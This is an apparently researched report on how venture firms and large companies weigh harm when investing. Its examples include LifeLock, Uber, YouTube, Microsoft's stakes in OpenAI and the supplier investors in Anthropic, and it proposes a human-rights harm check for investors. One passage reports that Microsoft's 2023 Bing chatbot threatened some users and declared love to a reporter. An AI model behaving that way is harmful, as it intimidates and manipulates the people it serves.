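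The memo on LifeLock contained warning signs. Cowan and his co-authors admired the company's message for conveying confidence without dwelling on how fraud alerts work, which is close to what the FTC objected to. They knew that LifeLock had failed a security audit by Barclays and that customer information was "not quite as secure as it should be". They nonetheless called the risk of a breach very low, and said one would be "disastrous for Life Lock" because nobody would trust an anti-fraud service that had lost its customers' data. The memo doesn't discuss how a breach would harm customers.

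LifeLock went public in 2012, and Symantec bought it for $2.3 billion in 2017. Bessemer's partners misjudged the regulator, but this hardly affected their return because the 2010 fine was small compared with what the company became worth. Bessemer described its memos as coming from "particularly beneficial early-stage decisions", according to a copy of its introduction to them on the website Upcarta.

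### Growing until the law changes

LifeLock's backers hoped to stay within the law, but other companies choose a business that the law forbids or doesn't clearly allow, and make changing the law part of their plan. The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), with Uber, Airbnb and Tesla among their examples. Many industries lobby before they act, but the companies Pollman and Barry describe often launch first, grow until a ban would anger many customers, and ask those customers to press officials when regulators step in.

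In October 2010, San Francisco and California regulators ordered Uber, then called UberCab, to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. The venture firm Benchmark led an $11 million investment in Uber in early 2011, and its partners almost certainly knew about the order, which was public. In September 2013, California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies, with rules on insurance and drivers' background checks.

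For an investor, a ban is one more way to lose the stake, but a company can make a ban less likely by growing. Suppose a service will be worth $1 billion if it stays legal, and the chance that officials ban it is 50% at ten thousand customers but 20% at a million. Reaching a million customers then adds $300 million to the service's expected value just by lowering the risk of a ban. If the company waits for permission, a rival could reach a million customers first. An investor who accepts these numbers will see legal risk as a reason to spend faster.

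The strategy suits start-ups better than large companies because start-ups have little to lose in court. A big taxi operator that ignored its regulator would risk losing its existing licences.

Breaking a rule doesn't always hurt people, and some of the rules in question deserved to be repealed. Limits on the number of taxis raised fares and protected the owners of existing licences, while rules on insurance and drivers' records protected passengers. The investor's calculation depends only on whether officials will enforce a rule, so it gives investors no reason to be more careful with rules that keep people safe.

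YouTube is only a partial case, because its founders relied on an untested reading of an existing statute and never set out to change it. The lesson in Sequoia's podcast notes is that "innovating on legal precedent is painful", which concerns the company's own difficulties and leaves out the owners of the copied programmes.

### How much the silence proves

These eight memos are a poor sample. Bessemer picked memos that flatter it, and firms don't publish the ones behind their failures. They also don't publish memos on companies they rejected because the product was dangerous, if any exist. If partners often rejected companies for that reason, the evidence would be in unpublished files.

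Like the memos, the refusals that firms publicise cite commercial reasons. According to Fortune (2016), a Bessemer partner turned down eBay because it dealt in stamps, coins and comic books, and another told a Facebook founder that Friendster, an earlier social network, had already won. The investor Chris Sacca passed on Dropbox because he expected Google to crush it. These stories are weak evidence, however, because firms tell them as jokes at their own expense and may leave out refusals on ethical grounds.

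Sequoia didn't choose to release the YouTube memo, so this kind of selection doesn't apply to it. Viacom's lawyers also had good reason to look for an admission that the investors expected infringement, and a line in the risk section saying so would have been very useful to them.

Partners also have a reason to leave things out of memos, because a memo can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A careful partner who thought a product probably broke the law would raise the matter by phone. Bessemer's partners wrote down legal risks in their 2006 LifeLock memo, so this caution can't explain all the gaps, though it may explain some at other firms or in later years.

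There is a little evidence about what partners discussed in person. Sze (2013), in *Why we invested in LinkedIn nine years ago*, reported that Greylock's partners split over LinkedIn, as they had over most of the firm's best investments, so a memo in favour can hide a real argument. Where anyone has described the argument, it was commercial:

- **Fiverr.** Fisher, Levine and Reshef (2011), in *Fiverr*, recorded their colleagues' reservations after the founder's presentation. The services on offer seemed eccentric, and a company that took 20% of each $5 sale might never earn much. The memo also mentions that moderators approved only about 40% of the services people proposed, but not what was wrong with the other 60%.
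- **Twitch.** Bessemer Venture Partners' *A look at the internal memos of Twitch and Periscope* (2016) recalls a long internal debate about whether enough people would watch others play video games.
- **Pinterest.** A Bessemer investor told Fortune (2019) that she and her colleague Jeremy Levine had worried only about how to win the deal.
- **YouTube.** Botha says that the decision was controversial inside Sequoia because few consumer internet companies had done well since the dot-com crash. In another Sequoia interview, he remembers people at other venture firms calling the idea insane, without saying why.

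None of these people had much reason to volunteer that they had discussed harm and gone ahead. Still, the accounts agree with the memos.

The better defence of the investors is that the products were tiny and worked differently then. *Pinterest IR* (Levine and Tavel, 2011) assessed a five-person company whose invitation-only site let users collect pictures of things to buy. Pinterest at first copied Twitter by showing people posts from accounts they followed. In 2022 a London coroner found that images about self-harm and depression on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of a 14-year-old girl, Molly Russell. Her family complained largely about automatic recommendations, which a reader of the 2011 memo would have had to imagine, along with an audience of hundreds of millions.

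Investors can underestimate how large a company will become even when they stand to profit from its growth. Roelof Botha's best case for YouTube was 30 million video views a day. Sequoia Capital's *Why We're Auctioning an NFT of Our 2005 YouTube Memo* puts the later figure at 5 billion, more than 160 times as many. Partners who did not foresee an audience that large could hardly have been expected to foresee its social effects.

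That defence works well for misinformation and effects on teenagers, but badly for copyright, home privacy and Yelp's treatment of merchants. Those harms did not depend on later features or a huge audience. The facts were already in the memos or in the product, and a partner could have raised them in a sentence. Memos for investments this small may contain very little about any kind of risk. *Twilio* (Cowan, Kurzweil and colleagues, 2009), which proposes investing $125,000 in a telephone software company, has no risk section.

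### What early investors have said since

Bessemer's look back at Twitch and Periscope, published in October 2016, is a useful test because the partners were writing with hindsight, after the products had become large. On Twitch, they had misjudged how to sell advertising and how much money the company would need. They had not foreseen that rivals would poach its star players, and had barely considered mobile phones. On Periscope, an app for live video from a phone, they regretted not investing more before Twitter bought it. In spring 2016, news organisations had reported a sexual assault and a suicide that people had broadcast live on Periscope. The post mentions neither, so in this case a lack of foresight can't explain the omission.

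Facebook's early backers have been more critical. Sean Parker, its first president and an early shareholder, told an Axios event in November 2017 that the founders had understood they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology, "and we did it anyway". No other insider has said as clearly that they knew at the time. But Parker was speaking twelve years after he left the company, when criticism of Facebook had become common, and people tend to overestimate in hindsight how much they once understood.

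Roger McNamee, who invested in Facebook and advised its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, gives a different account in *Zucked* (2019). He says that he was an enthusiast until 2016, when he noticed hostile political content spreading through Facebook groups, and that he wrote to Zuckerberg and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, shortly before the US election. If he is right, he had failed to see the risk despite being close to the company for years, rather than seeing it and disregarding it.

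Uber's investors have commented mostly on how the company treated its staff and its board. In February 2017, after a former engineer described sexual harassment at Uber, Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein published an open letter saying that they had tried for years to influence the company's culture from the inside and had reached a dead end. In August, Benchmark sued the founder, Travis Kalanick, alleging that he had hidden serious misconduct when he won control of additional board seats. Benchmark had reason to present itself as deceived, and it dropped the suit in early 2018 when a large new investor invested. The suit was about what Kalanick had concealed, whereas Uber had operated openly without taxi licences.

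## How large companies decided to invest in AI developers

The best-documented corporate investment in an AI company is the $1 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2019. Two lawsuits have made public much of Microsoft's internal debate. Its executives feared falling behind Google, losing OpenAI, a well-known customer, to Amazon, and hearing OpenAI criticize them in public. In the pre-deal emails that reporters have quoted, no executive asks whether the technology could injure anyone.

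One of the lawsuits is the US government's antitrust case against Google, which brought out a heavily redacted Microsoft email from June 2019. In the other, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it as a charity, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from that case and cautions that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

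Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence of greed and broken promises, so they had little reason to file an email about safety. Microsoft's lawyers did have a reason, because Musk accused the company of helping to betray a mission to develop AI for humanity's benefit, and a record of careful safety checks would have helped its defence.

### A customer that cost too much

In 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI's computing business from Amazon by selling it $60 million of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, for $10 million. Emails in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* show that Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, and that OpenAI was using up the computing in half that time. Microsoft justified the deal in an internal presentation by the reputation Azure would gain among AI developers.

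In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, then asked Microsoft for computing worth about $300 million at list prices so that a team of five programs could play. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, was willing to book a modest loss as a marketing expense, but he calculated that this deal would cost about $150 million more than the existing contract. Altman offered to share technology with Microsoft's Xbox division instead. The Xbox team was interested but would not cover the $35–50 million of extra Azure credits, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

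In January 2018, Microsoft again considered whether to give OpenAI more money. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had heard that Elon Musk thought OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people can. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, didn't believe this and couldn't see what Microsoft would gain from giving OpenAI more money. Harry Shum, who ran AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

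Microsoft executives' main worry about refusing was what OpenAI would do next. Scott pictured it leaving angrily for Amazon and insulting Microsoft. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would also make a major invention and Amazon would share in it. He thought Microsoft should walk away only if it was sure that OpenAI would produce nothing unique. Venture capitalists reason similarly when they regret the successful companies they turned down more than the failed ones they backed.

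### Why Microsoft changed its mind

By June 2019, Google's progress had changed Scott's mind about game-playing AI projects. In an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott 2019), he told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been wrong to dismiss them as stunts, because the infrastructure behind them had turned out to be good for training language models. Google had published the design of one such model, BERT, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own copy. In that time, Google put BERT into its products and moved on to larger models. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the deal.

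Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own systems. In Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft's CEO Over OpenAI Investment*, Nadella recalls Gates predicting that the company would burn the billion dollars, but also says it was "not that hard" to convince people. Scott and Hood made the request to the board in a confidential memo, which GeekWire describes in its coverage of the trial. They argued that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build a rival programme quickly, and that a customer working at the frontier of AI would show Microsoft what infrastructure Azure needed.

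OpenAI had just set up a company under its charity and capped what investors could earn from it. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers put Microsoft's cap at twenty times its investment, or $20 billion. If the investment would either reach the cap or fail completely, a 5% chance of success was enough to break even on average. Hood thought the cap was so high that it barely limited anyone, and she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling computing to OpenAI than from the investment itself.

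According to the same filing, Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, but the company began with half to press OpenAI to commercialise its work. This is a litigant's account, but Microsoft did have an option to invest a second billion. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman called a $100 million revenue target important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming in 2022. Microsoft was investing in stages, as companies often do with risky projects, and the only known test for the next stage was sales.

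Scott testified that the checks before the 2019 deal covered technology, finances, legal issues and governance. A Microsoft lawyer told The American Lawyer (2026) that "extensive diligence" had turned up no conditions on Musk's donations. In March 2018, Scott had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue those plans. When Musk's lawyer asked whether anyone had checked compliance with nonprofit law, Scott said he didn't know. The legal checks described in court dealt with other people's claims on OpenAI, which could have cost Microsoft money.

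As Microsoft's investments in OpenAI grew, it also began to fear depending on the company. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become the next IBM, which had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers and then lost its lead. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers and had to take scarce machines from its own AI teams. A January 2023 memo to the board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

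### Whether anyone raised safety

In the early emails, the concern closest to safety was about image. Zander reported in 2017 that the marketing staff thought Nadella wanted nothing to do with "machines beating humans", though Zander believed they were taking the instruction too literally. Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist who chaired Microsoft's committee on AI ethics, suggested steering OpenAI towards AI that extends human abilities. He suspected that OpenAI's game project was meant to show how AI could crush people, because Musk wanted the public to worry about its power. Horvitz came closer than any colleague to discussing danger, but he was questioning OpenAI's motives more than assessing the risk.

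News coverage could have given Microsoft's executives a reason to ask about misuse. In February 2019, five months before the company invested in OpenAI, OpenAI had held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The two companies promised to keep safety at the centre when they announced the investment, but their press release is poor evidence of what their boards discussed.

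Their doubts about AGI explain part of the silence. An executive who thinks a laboratory is years from building anything powerful has little reason to study what a powerful system might do, and GPT-2 could write only a few plausible paragraphs. The redacted parts of Scott's email may also cover more than Google. Doubts about AGI are a much weaker excuse for January 2023, when ChatGPT had about 100 million users and Microsoft was about to put the technology into its own products.

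Some people inside Microsoft foresaw harm to outsiders. In September 2026 a court unsealed documents from the copyright suit that *The New York Times* and other news organisations have brought against Microsoft and OpenAI. *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (Moren, 2026) quotes the news organisations' account of warnings by Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, who called the collection of news articles for training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that staff at both companies expected AI tools to replace publishers. It is unclear whether any of this reached the people who decided on the investments. Hecht was describing a loss to publishers, which would become Microsoft's only if they won in court.

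### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. No lawsuit has released emails showing how Amazon and Google decided to invest in it, so their reasons have to be inferred from the terms of the investments.

Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and it had invested $8 billion by April 2026. That month it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, partly on chips that Amazon designs. The deal gave Amazon a very large customer and a showcase for its chips.

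Google's position is odder because its Gemini models compete with Claude. It was among Anthropic's early large backers and kept investing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google put several billion dollars into the May 2026 funding round under an earlier commitment. Google also rents its chips to Anthropic, so if Claude beats Gemini, Google still earns rent and owns part of Anthropic.

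Nothing in the published terms indicates that the two investors chose Anthropic partly for its caution. The milestones that Augment Pulse reports for Amazon's money are commercial. A supporter could still argue that caution played a part, since Anthropic describes itself as a safety company and Amazon's 2023 announcement mentioned both companies' commitment to safe training and deployment.

### What the investors got for their money

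In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of these three partnerships. They found that the cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted, control certain decisions and be the exclusive supplier. The AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The investors could also see sensitive technical and financial information that was unavailable to outsiders. The staff worried that developers would find it hard to switch suppliers and that rivals would struggle to get computing power and engineers. The study didn't cover safety, but a safety reviewer would also need information about how a model performs.

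Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked whether each partnership amounted to a merger, and in each case decided that it could not investigate further.

| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Google in Anthropic | Amazon in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Exclusive supplier from 2019, since ended | One of several suppliers | Main supplier in the original deal |
| Board | No seat; a non-voting observer from late 2023 to July 2024 | No seat | No seat |
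| Consent or votes | Approval of "Major Decisions" | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |
| British decision | Material influence since 2019, but not control (March 2025) | No material influence (November 2024) | Anthropic's British business too small for the merger rules (September 2024) |

Microsoft had the strongest formal rights. Its $1 billion made up 85% of what OpenAI's outside partners had contributed, and partners who had contributed a majority of the total had to approve changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Michael Wetter, who runs corporate development at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had never refused a request. The reported list of major decisions that needed approval doesn't include releasing a new model.

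Microsoft also had influence over OpenAI that its contracts did not grant. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and told Microsoft only a few minutes before it told Altman. By the next evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a subsidiary that could hire Altman and his staff, which Microsoft estimated would cost about $25 billion. During the talks on a new board, Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. He testified that both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI, and that OpenAI could have ignored his advice. A few weeks later, Microsoft took an observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining such partnerships, according to Fortune (2024).

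### When the investor is also a supplier

A fund earns money only from its shares, while a cloud company also earns money by selling computing to the company it owns part of. The two can therefore see different risks in the same deal.

Suppose a cloud company buys $5 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer agrees to spend $10 billion a year on its services. If a quarter of that spending is profit, the cloud company recovers its $5 billion in two years. If the developer then collapses, the cloud company breaks even, while a fund that bought the same shares loses its whole investment. The profit doesn't count as a gain from the investment if the developer would have bought the computing anyway, but suppliers fear losing the customer to a rival that invests, as Microsoft feared with Amazon in 2018.

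An investor that also supplies the developer's computing can lose more than its investment, because it must build the data centres first. Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, was "upwards of $100 billion", compared with $13 billion of investment. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would have been left with buildings and chips planned around one customer, although it could have rented some of them to others.

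Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made these relationships unusually visible. The details in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) come from the prospectus, which describes the company to buyers of its shares. Seven companies bought about $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sold chips or computing to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

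Google paid about $10 billion for shares in Anthropic. Before the sale, Anthropic could call on another $20 billion from Google if it met certain conditions. The purchase counted towards that sum, so $10 billion of conditional financing remains. AMD bought $2.5 billion of shares, which used up half of its promise to buy shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get the combined $12.5 billion.

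Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, supplies its computing equipment and has offered to lend it money towards the rent. If Anthropic borrowed the money and then got into trouble, Broadcom could lose a customer's payments, its loan and the value of its shares at once.

The shares in the private sale carry no vote on general matters, and neither do the larger holdings of Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%). Suppliers get their leverage from contracts that set when Anthropic can draw money, which deliveries release it, and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

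A supplier therefore has mixed reasons to care about safety. If an accident bankrupted the developer, the supplier would lose more than a fund would, because it would lose a customer and perhaps its loans as well as its stake. But a developer that delayed a model for six months to test it would earn less in the meantime and might buy less computing. Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). The company's total commitments are about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 2026. A company with bills that large can't easily slow down, and the suppliers that lend to it and build for it are counting on it to keep growing.

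Owning shares in several developers weakens a computing supplier's interest in the success of any one of them. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring and now owns shares in Anthropic too. It can tolerate one of them falling behind as long as the industry as a whole keeps buying computing.

### What a corporate committee could add

These deals were far bigger than a corporate venture arm's usual investments. At Microsoft, the chief technology officer and the finance chief, Amy Hood, went straight to the board. But Hood's interest in Azure sales was typical of corporate venture arms, which seek new business more often than financial returns.

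Large companies often have staff who check products for harm before release, which few venture firms can match. *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), which Microsoft published ten days after announcing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI, explained that the company had been building its responsible AI organisation since 2017. Microsoft therefore had reviewers in 2019, when its board voted on the first $1 billion. Neither Scott's testimony about the checks nor the reported parts of the board memo mention these reviewers.

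After Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. It is the clearest known case of a corporate investor having its own safety staff review a developer's models before customers could use them, but the product teams bypassed the board. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, agreed in her deposition that one reason for the firing was his failure to tell the directors that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without the joint board's review. She also agreed that he had misrepresented which GPT-4 features the joint board had approved.

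McCauley was defending her own decision, but there is other evidence about the test in India. *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had run it in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the test, then confirmed it. The company, an investor with staff on the safety board, had skipped the board's review to try out its own product.

Microsoft soon found that an investor can be blamed for an AI developer's faults. In February 2023 it released a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to a reporter. Newspapers covered it as Microsoft's chatbot, and few readers would have blamed OpenAI. Within about ten days of the release, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

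A company that expects to sell the technology under its own name could have its reviewers test the developer's current model before the vote. They could add a page to the investment memo on how the model might affect users and outsiders, and say what they would need to see before the next payment. Microsoft tied its next investment to $100 million of revenue, and could also have tied it to passing a review. A review would cost little compared with a billion-dollar investment, though a developer with several eager investors might refuse it.

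The reviewers would also need some power. On a corporate committee that has to be nearly unanimous, a head of product safety with a vote could come close to having a veto. A reviewer who only advises the executive sponsoring the deal would have much less power. In 2019 the two executives who asked Microsoft's board for the money also described the risks to the board.

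## How to check a start-up for harm to society before investing

Investors reject most companies early and have little time for the rest, so a harm check has to fit that process. The partner who first reads a pitch needs less than an hour to rule out forbidden uses and note who might get hurt. Rating the harms and testing the product take days, so they can wait until due diligence, which few companies reach. Many firms would have to create such a check from scratch. UK Private Capital (2026), a British industry body, reports that fewer than half of the funds in the survey of 56 investors mentioned earlier cover responsible AI in due diligence.

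The best public model for checking a start-up for harm to society is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They aren't legally binding, but they cover companies of every size and sector, so they apply to both a venture firm and the start-up it funds. They set out human rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and answering for harm to people's rights.

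### Which harms to count

Before looking at any company, a firm has to decide whether to check for all serious harms or only those that threaten its returns. The narrower check fits the job of general partners, who manage other people's money and have promised to make it grow. It also gives the committee a number to compare with the rest of the deal. But it misses any damage beyond what the company could pay for, and all damage that happens after the fund expects to sell.

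In ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, Paul Fehlinger of Project Liberty Institute, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, writes that investors are only beginning to separate AI's effects on financial performance from its effects on society. The United Nations commentary on the Guiding Principles lets a company use its ordinary risk system for human rights, provided that the system covers risks to the people affected as well as to the company.

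A workable compromise is to list every serious harm in the investment memo and estimate separately what each might cost the fund. The committee can still approve a deal that endangers outsiders, but it will know that it is doing so. A firm that plans to turn down profitable deals because of such harms should tell its limited partners before they commit their money.

### Excluded uses and the people affected

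The check starts with a short list of uses that the firm will not fund. The law already prohibits some of them. Since February 2025, for example, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A firm can add others, such as secret surveillance of private individuals. The list should name uses instead of technologies, because the same face recognition software can unlock a phone or identify protesters.

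A junior employee can check a start-up against a list of excluded uses in minutes, and founders can't argue their way around it. But the list is little help with general-purpose products, which have no single use to exclude. For these, the partner can ask founders which customers they would turn away and how they would find out what customers were doing with the product.

Companies that pass the screen need a list of the people their product could affect. The list should include users, people whose data the product holds, people who will use it even though it wasn't designed for them, and people it makes decisions about, like the applicants in the earlier job-screening example. Under the UN commentary, companies should pay special attention to groups at heightened risk.

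In an afternoon, the deal team can draw up a first list of the people a product might harm, but it will tend to think of people like itself. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking ctrl*, a guide for technology investors, says due diligence can't work without consulting the people affected, and recommends digital rights groups as sources. Confidentiality makes this awkward before a deal, but investors can avoid much of the problem by describing the type of product without naming the company. The UN commentary also accepts independent experts where direct consultation isn't possible, so an investor who can't convene a panel of teenagers could reasonably call a school counsellor instead.

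### Severity first, then likelihood

Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles, a company judges the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can undo it. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's official guide to the principles, defines scale as how grave the harm is and scope as how many people it affects. It calls a harm irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as before. Compensation reduces severity only to the extent that it can do this, so a legal settlement does not make a death less severe, even though the settlement is what would appear in an investor's financial model.

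A harm can be severe in scale, scope or irreversibility alone, which is a good reason not to average the three. Suppose a committee scores each from 1 to 4. A defect that kills a handful of people might get 4 for scale, 1 for scope and 4 for irreversibility. A flaw that wrongly delays benefit payments to millions might get 3, 4 and 2. Both average 3, so the average doesn't show that one of them kills people. The committee can avoid this by recording the highest score with a sentence explaining it.

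Counting the kinds of harm a technology could cause is a poor way to judge how serious they are. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built with the fund manager Alphinity. An investor counts how many of nine environmental and social topics a use of AI affects, whether the effects are good or bad. Eight or more make its impact level high, four to seven medium, and three or fewer low. A chatbot that endangers children's lives but affects only health, privacy and customer relations would therefore rate low. A delivery-planning tool with slight effects on eight topics would rate high. The count is one of three inputs, alongside regulatory risk and the scope of the impact, and the researchers meant it for a first look at whole industries, so a committee should not use it to decide which harms to discuss.

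Ordinary risk assessment combines severity with probability. The UN guide treats severity as the main factor and uses probability mainly to help decide which harms to deal with first. Applied literally, this could rule out products like cars and painkillers, which kill people but leave society better off. An investor can instead use probability to decide how much precaution to demand, while keeping grave harms on the list even if they seem unlikely. Probability estimates for a new product are little more than guesses, often by someone who wants the deal to go through.

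The estimate of injuries should use the founders' own growth forecast. If the financial model assumes 20 million users, the estimate should too. Investors who value a company on the basis of a large audience can't fairly say they never imagined one, although investors in YouTube and Pinterest could say that about the audiences those companies reached.

Misuse needs a separate check because a product can work as designed and still help a stalker or a fraudster. The useful questions are who would want to misuse it, how much skill they would need, and whether the company would notice. Some founders will point out that a determined criminal can misuse anything, so the committee also needs to ask whether the product makes the crime much easier.

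### Testing the product and the founders' answers

A questionnaire costs little and gives the investor a written record to compare with later events. But founders can write a safety policy just so they can say they have one, so each important answer should come with evidence, such as a complaint log or test results. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) published a bank of questions on responsible AI that links general questions to more detailed ones, which helps investors follow up on vague answers.

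Investors already do hands-on product testing to protect their money, and they can use similar tests to check for harm. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a checklist from the University of Tennessee, begins with a 15-minute call in which the investor requests a live demonstration using inputs chosen on the spot, to catch companies that secretly use human workers in place of AI. On the same call, the investor could give the product a request it ought to refuse. A longer test might take two days, with an adult tester posing as a vulnerable user. Testing can't cover features that don't exist yet, and results may change when a start-up switches to a new version of the AI model it rents from a larger company.

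Founders' reactions to questions about harm are also evidence. The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool* quotes Rosenberg of Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that invests in AI, saying of founders, "Those that welcome the discussion are all the more attractive to us." Founders will learn to welcome the discussion once they know it attracts investors. It is harder to fake an answer about the worst thing a user has done with the product, who dealt with it, and what the company changed.

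The firm has to choose who judges the results. The deal team knows the product best, but its members get credit for closing deals and may share in the profits. An outside reviewer, such as a security specialist or a child psychiatrist, has knowledge the firm lacks and no stake in the company. Hiring one takes money and time, which matters when rivals are bidding, and a reviewer who hopes for more work may soften the findings. For modest risks, a partner from outside the deal team could be enough. For severe risks, that partner could choose an outside reviewer, whose report should go to the committee unedited.

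### Refuse, fix first or invest with conditions

An investor should refuse to invest if a harm is severe and nobody knows how to prevent it, or if the founders won't discuss it. If the company could fix the problem in a few weeks, the investor can make the fix a condition of closing. If the fix needs the new money, such as hiring a team to handle reports of abuse, the investor can fund the work and attach conditions to the deal. Radical Ventures recommends working out what the safeguards will require before investing, so that the company raises enough to pay for them.

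Having the founders fix a problem before the deal closes is usually the strongest option because they still need the money. Under the Guiding Principles, a company whose business partner causes harm should use whatever influence it has, try to gain more, for instance by acting with others, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. A venture fund can't easily end the relationship because shares in a private company are hard to sell. The decision before closing therefore matters more to a venture fund than to a holder of listed shares.

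Refusing to invest doesn't stop a product if another fund pays for it. That is a reason to invest with conditions, but only if the investor can enforce them.

Because a start-up can change its product and customers within months, the memo should also record what will prompt another review. The UN commentary lists new activities, market entry, product launches, policy changes and changes in the operating environment as prompts, and also calls for regular reviews. An investor can set more specific triggers, such as a first report of serious injury, and name a partner to watch for them. The next funding round is a good time for a full review, because the investor must then decide whether to put in more money.

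### The published tools

The Responsible AI Due Diligence Tool is the tool closest to a venture firm's needs. Two investor networks, Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, built it with Project Liberty Institute and released it in December 2025. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes questions that vary by sector and by the company's stage. They cover the company's strengths and blind spots, its dependence on other companies' models, and how its choices of data and suppliers affect user trust and compliance. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) calls the tool a first version and warns against sending it to founders as a form. These descriptions focus on weaknesses in the company, so an investor who wants to count all serious harms should also apply the UN severity test.

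Reframe Venture was previously called VentureESG. The network began in 2021 and trained investors to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. In *Reframing Venture Capital*, it explained that people misunderstood the term ESG, which lost it opportunities. It still used the old name in June 2025, when Project Liberty Institute (2025) announced a partnership with it, and changed the name later that year.

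Responsible Innovation Labs, a US non-profit, published voluntary commitments for start-ups and their investors in November 2023. General Catalyst and dozens of other venture firms signed. The commitments cover support from senior leaders, openness about how the company uses AI, forecasting of risks and benefits, testing, and continuing improvement. Signatories face no penalty for ignoring them, and the commitments are too general to determine whether a particular product is safe enough to fund.

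The UN human rights office applies the Guiding Principles to technology through its B-Tech project. In March 2023 it published a tool for institutional investors, mainly for talks with companies they already own. Altiorem's *Human rights risks in tech* summarises the tool's "engagement cards", which list questions on subjects such as automated decisions, high-risk customers and conflict zones, and come with a method for rating the company's answers. Project Liberty Institute and B-Tech are updating the UN's investor guidance to cover private markets too. PRI, a UN-backed investor network, publishes the *Responsible Investment DDQ for Venture Capital Limited Partners*, which contains questions limited partners can ask a fund about its own methods.

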